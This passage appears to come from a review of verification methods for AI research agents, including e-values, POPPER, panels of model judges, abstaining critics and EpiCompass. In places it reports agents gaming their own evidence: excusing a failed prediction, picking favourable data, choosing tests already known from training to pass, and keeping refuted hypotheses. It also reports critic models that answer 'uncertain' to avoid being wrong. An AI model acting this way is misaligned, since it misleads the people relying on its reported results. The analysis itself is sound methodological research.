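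Even a legitimate merger risks double counting. The evidence for the parents has already raised the prior of the merged hypothesis, so the agent shouldn't count the same results again as new support. The average merged hypothesis also starts just above the threshold of 0.8, so the agent can declare it supported even if a test leaves its probability unchanged or lowers it slightly. If the agent adds an exception to accommodate an awkward compound, that compound can't then count as a successful prediction.

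Takahara and Mizoguchi report that the agent checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't examined when it formed the rules. The results of these checks could not have contributed to the priors, and the simulation could have contradicted the predictions. The results are therefore better evidence for the rules than the final probabilities of 0.90 to 0.97 that the agent assigned.

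## Checks that do not depend on the agent's own judgement

A check, such as Takahara and Mizoguchi's test of the final rules on new compounds, is independent to the extent that the agent does not control the data, the verdict or the stopping rule. If the agent picks the data after looking at them, it can choose favourable ones. If it gives the verdict, it can excuse a failed prediction, as one agent did when it submitted the isopropyl ester it had just ruled out. If it decides when to stop, it can keep testing until it gets a favourable result by chance.

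The stopping rule's effect on false positives is easy to underestimate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulates researchers who test their data 100 times as the data accumulate. Repeated testing produced false positives in 37.6% of the simulated studies, instead of the intended 5%.

*CONFIRM* (2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research in which the agent plans the analysis but doesn't calculate the results or decide the verdict. The agent turns a question into a plan that specifies the groups to compare and the thresholds for a verdict. Before anyone reads the outcome data, the software freezes the plan and computes an identifier from its contents, so a later change would be detectable. Fixed scripts then produce every number, and the thresholds determine the verdict. The agent can still write a poor plan, but it can't adjust the plan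 to suit the results.

### Ranking the common checks

By this standard, common checks rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Data outside the agent's control? | Verdict? | Stopping rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same model | No, it reads the agent's account | Hardly, since it tends to make the same mistakes | Only if the scaffold fixes the number of reviews |
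| Panel of different models | No | Partly | Only if the scaffold fixes the number of reviews |
| Code that the agent writes and runs | Usually | Partly, since the agent chooses the calculation | No |
| Fixed program with a frozen plan | Yes, unless the model saw the data in training | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory experiment with criteria fixed beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program that scores hypotheses, like the one in HypoAgent, is also independent of the agent's judgement, but it measures only how well a hypothesis fits. Proof checkers don't fit neatly into the table, because they need no data and the stopping rule doesn't matter. A valid proof is valid however many attempts failed before it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal verifiers highest and model opinion lowest. But proof checkers can settle few questions about the natural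 world, and *RSI for Science* describes the tests available for such questions as noisy, delayed, costly and sometimes destructive.

A panel of models provides less evidence than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better, and measured the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. They then calculated how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth:

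n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies didn't help, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models from the same developer share more errors. Both studies found that more accurate models share more errors.

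Laboratory results rank highest among these checks only if their interpretation is also independent of the agent's judgement. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny showed how much its success depended on how it had identified them.

Such checks are still rare inside the loop. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, most of them for computational research, nine ran a closed loop. Seven only reran their experiments mechanically, and an eighth had a check that no outsider had validated. The ninth had a validated check, but it predates language models.

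### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

An agent in a hypothesis loop has to choose each test based on the result of the last one, so freezing the whole plan is awkward. E-values can let the agent choose tests this way without inflating the false positive rate. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from data. Its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null.

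The usual illustration is a bet. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and a player who doubts it starts with one dollar and stakes half her money on heads at every toss. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so on average she gains nothing. After six heads in a row she has 1.5⁶, or $11.39. Under a fair coin this is unlikely, because if she had a more than 10% chance of holding $10 or more, her average would exceed one dollar. In general, for an e-value *E* and an error rate α,

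P(*E* ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

if the null hypothesis is true. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 10.

The player's money after several tosses is the product of the multipliers so far. Whatever has already happened, the next multiplier averages at most 1, so the expected product after the next toss is never higher than the current one. This is close to the martingale property of rational belief. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that no choice of when to quit can therefore make a fair game favourable. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), this holds for any stopping rule, mainly because the player's money can't fall below zero. A related result, Ville's inequality, shows that the chance of the product ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Researchers can therefore check the product after every test and stop as soon as it reaches 1/α.

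### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* describes POPPER, an agent system that Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built on this idea. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them.

POPPER starts with a hypothesis from a person or a model. A design agent derives a testable implication, seeing only how the datasets are organised and the results of earlier tests. A separate model call rejects tests that don't bear on the hypothesis. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis, and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value with the formula

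*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together, and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α before the tests run out.

In one run, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling protein of the immune system. The published figures fit κ = ½, which makes each e-value 1/(2√*p*):

| Test | p-value | E-value | Product |
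|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein interact with proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the IL-2 pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product exceeded 10 at the last test, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. The e-value of 0.5 for the test without a result is inferred from the published total. Leaving out that e-value would make the product about 61, which is also above 10.

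POPPER can stop testing at any time, but this makes its threshold harder to pass with a single test. With κ = ½, one test alone needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, whereas an ordinary test at the same error rate needs only 0.1 or less. POPPER will therefore miss some true hypotheses that a single well-planned test would have caught.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research and on hypotheses about which genes regulate two immune proteins. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. The table gives the range across the three datasets, with α = 0.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model:

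| Method | False positives | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8–10% | 58–64% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13–34% | 61–90% |
| POPPER with the model estimating the strength of the evidence | 2–18% | 19–43% |
| P-values combined by Fisher's method, a standard formula | 17–31% | 65–80% |
| ReAct agent | 0–8% | 1–38% |

The version most relevant to self-assessed confidence runs the same kinds of tests but has the model judge the strength of the evidence by estimating how probable each result is under each hypothesis. It was too lenient on two datasets and too strict on the third, and it accepted fewer true hypotheses on all three.

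Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also worked on two of the immune-protein tasks each, 18 in total. Their error rates and power were close to POPPER's, but POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The speed result is better supported than the accuracy result, because with only nine true and nine false hypotheses, the comparison could have missed even a large difference in accuracy.

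### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on false positives is a theorem, but its premises concern what the agent does. One premise is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each test must be true as well. The ZAP70 run probably violates this premise. Even if ZAP70 doesn't regulate IL-2, its activity could correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes because the same immune cells use both. The test would then tend to favour a false hypothesis. Shuffling the columns removes such correlations, so the measured error rates can't show how often this happens in real data.

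The p-values must also be valid given everything the agent has already seen. If an agent ran the same test on the same data ten times and multiplied the e-values, a p-value below about 0.16 would be enough to pass, which raises the false positive rate from 10% to about 16%. POPPER instructs the design agent to avoid redundant tests. The model also should not have learned from its training data how the tests will come out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it could then choose the tests that will succeed, and they recommend datasets it is unlikely to have seen.

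How well these premises hold depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about IL-2 using the same formula. In 128 failed runs, the most common fault was misreading a p-value (36%), and 17% involved tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis. In one false positive, the agent set out to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. But its code analyzed only the gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and produced a highly significant p-value that had no bearing on IL-2.

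Even a perfect run limits errors for only one hypothesis at a time. An agent that submits many hypotheses, most of them false, can still end up with mostly false findings. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) likewise notes that e-values account for repeated looks over time, but not for a search across many possibilities. Other procedures can use e-values to control the false discovery rate across a set of hypotheses. Madras and colleagues draw on these procedures, but Huang and colleagues left them for future work.

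### Critics that answer "uncertain"

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to have models criticise each other's claims. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tests this with five models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. The critics often answered "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict that could be wrong, which greatly increased false negatives.

A low count of false discoveries means little when a critic accepts few or no claims. If 10 claims are true and 10 are false, a critic that labels all 20 "uncertain" makes no false discoveries but misses every true claim. Its false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false, is undefined because it accepted none. The rate was also undefined in many of the benchmark's conditions.

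Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious in this way. GPT-5.4 instead accepted nearly every claim, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. When a model accepts nearly everything, that rate is close to the share of false claims in the test, so the criticism had filtered out almost nothing. Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate for every model tested. Because adding a critic made some models stricter and another more lenient, a scaffold designer can't assume that it will make a loop stricter.

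### When withholding an answer helps

Answering "uncertain" is sometimes right, but it lowers the error rate only if most of the withheld answers would have been wrong, since withholding answers at random leaves the rate unchanged.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) takes this decision away from the language model. The model splits a scientific claim into conditions. A separate model, the same in every experiment, then scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system applies a fixed rule, rejecting the claim if the evidence contradicts any essential condition and accepting it only if the evidence supports all of them. Its confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition, and it withholds the verdict if this falls below a threshold. One well-supported condition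 can therefore produce high confidence even when there is no evidence about another.

Abdaljalil and colleagues report that errors fall sharply, often by half, as the system withholds more answers. But on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, withholding only the least confident 20% of answers slightly raised the error rate for all six language models, from 44% to 46% for the most accurate one.

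On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same step lowered the error rate from about 60% to 50%, but a control experiment casts doubt on this result. With the evidence check switched off, the system defaulted to a noncommittal answer and scored 100%. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat that score as an artefact of the control, but a system that always gives the same answer can score 100% only if that answer is correct for every claim in the sample. If so, the SciFact results can't show whether the system recognises a claim that the evidence supports.

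### Computed evidence, self-assessed belief

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold, EpiCompass, that puts an independent check inside the loop but leaves the final judgement to the agent. Each hypothesis is a formula that a computer can run. After every experiment, a program runs all the hypotheses on all the data so far. It labels each result as supporting a hypothesis, conflicting with it or neither, based on the size of the prediction error. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, by contrast, lets the agent certify its own evidence.

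The language model reads these labels and divides its belief among the hypotheses. When it proposes a new hypothesis, it writes four candidates and picks the one that best combines support from the evidence with a promising new direction. The scaffold also lists experiments that no hypothesis explains and pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has distinguished. When the agent first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the full record and lets it revise the answer, run more experiments or submit it unchanged.

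Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with a ReAct agent and an adapted version of POPPER, which tested the agent's hypothesis before submission and reported whether it passed. The table shows how often each found the right law in simulations with altered physics and with enzyme reactions:

| Task and model | ReAct | Adapted POPPER | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
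| Physics, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Physics, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Enzymes, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 64.2% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Enzymes, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 87.7% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| Enzymes, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1% | 67.9% | 85.2% |

EpiCompass came first every time, but with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite it led POPPER by only three of the 81 enzyme tasks. The falsification tests didn't always help, and with Gemini-3.7-Flash they lowered the agent's score on enzymes by 17 points.

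On the physics tasks, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis in 15.7% of runs with ReAct and 9.5% with EpiCompass. Claims that the agent's own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Failures to explore the right hypotheses fell only slightly, from 16.9% to 14.8%, so computed labels seem more useful for judging hypotheses than for thinking of them.

Removing the belief updates lowered accuracy on enzymes from 79.0% to 67.9%, so having the model restate its beliefs apparently helped when it had computed evidence to work from. But no version of the experiment let the agent label the evidence itself, so the results can't separate the benefit of an independent check from that of keeping an organised record.

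### Passing a test and being the best explanation

In another set of simulated worlds, the agents had to submit both a law of motion and an explanation in words. A judge model scored the explanation against experts' criteria. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, EpiCompass had an error in predicted motion of 0.012, compared with 0.121 for the ReAct agent. Its explanation score was slightly lower, at 0.506 compared with 0.539. With only 33 runs, that difference may be due to chance, but the better predictions evidently didn't bring better explanations.

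Statistical checks have a similar limit. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes automatic checks on brain-imaging analyses and says they establish only that an analysis can support its claim, "not which analysis is best". POPPER compares a hypothesis with the null hypothesis, which offers no explanation. Rejecting the null hypothesis that ZAP70 has nothing to do with IL-2 leaves several explanations possible: ZAP70 may regulate IL-2, IL-2 may affect ZAP70, or both may respond to something else. An inference to the best explanation has to compare these with each other.

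Benchmarks can reward agents for comparing competing explanations, but they may give it little weight. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), which scores open-ended discovery agents, gives ten points for confirming a finding on independent data under criteria fixed in advance, and one point for proposing a measurement on which the main competing explanations would disagree.

Even when a test's data, verdict and stopping rule are all independent of the agent, the test can depend on which rival hypotheses someone has thought of. A laboratory could run the hot-water test for lead with no agent involved and the criteria fixed beforehand, and thallium would still pass as lead. A chemist who had never considered thallium would have no reason to doubt the test.
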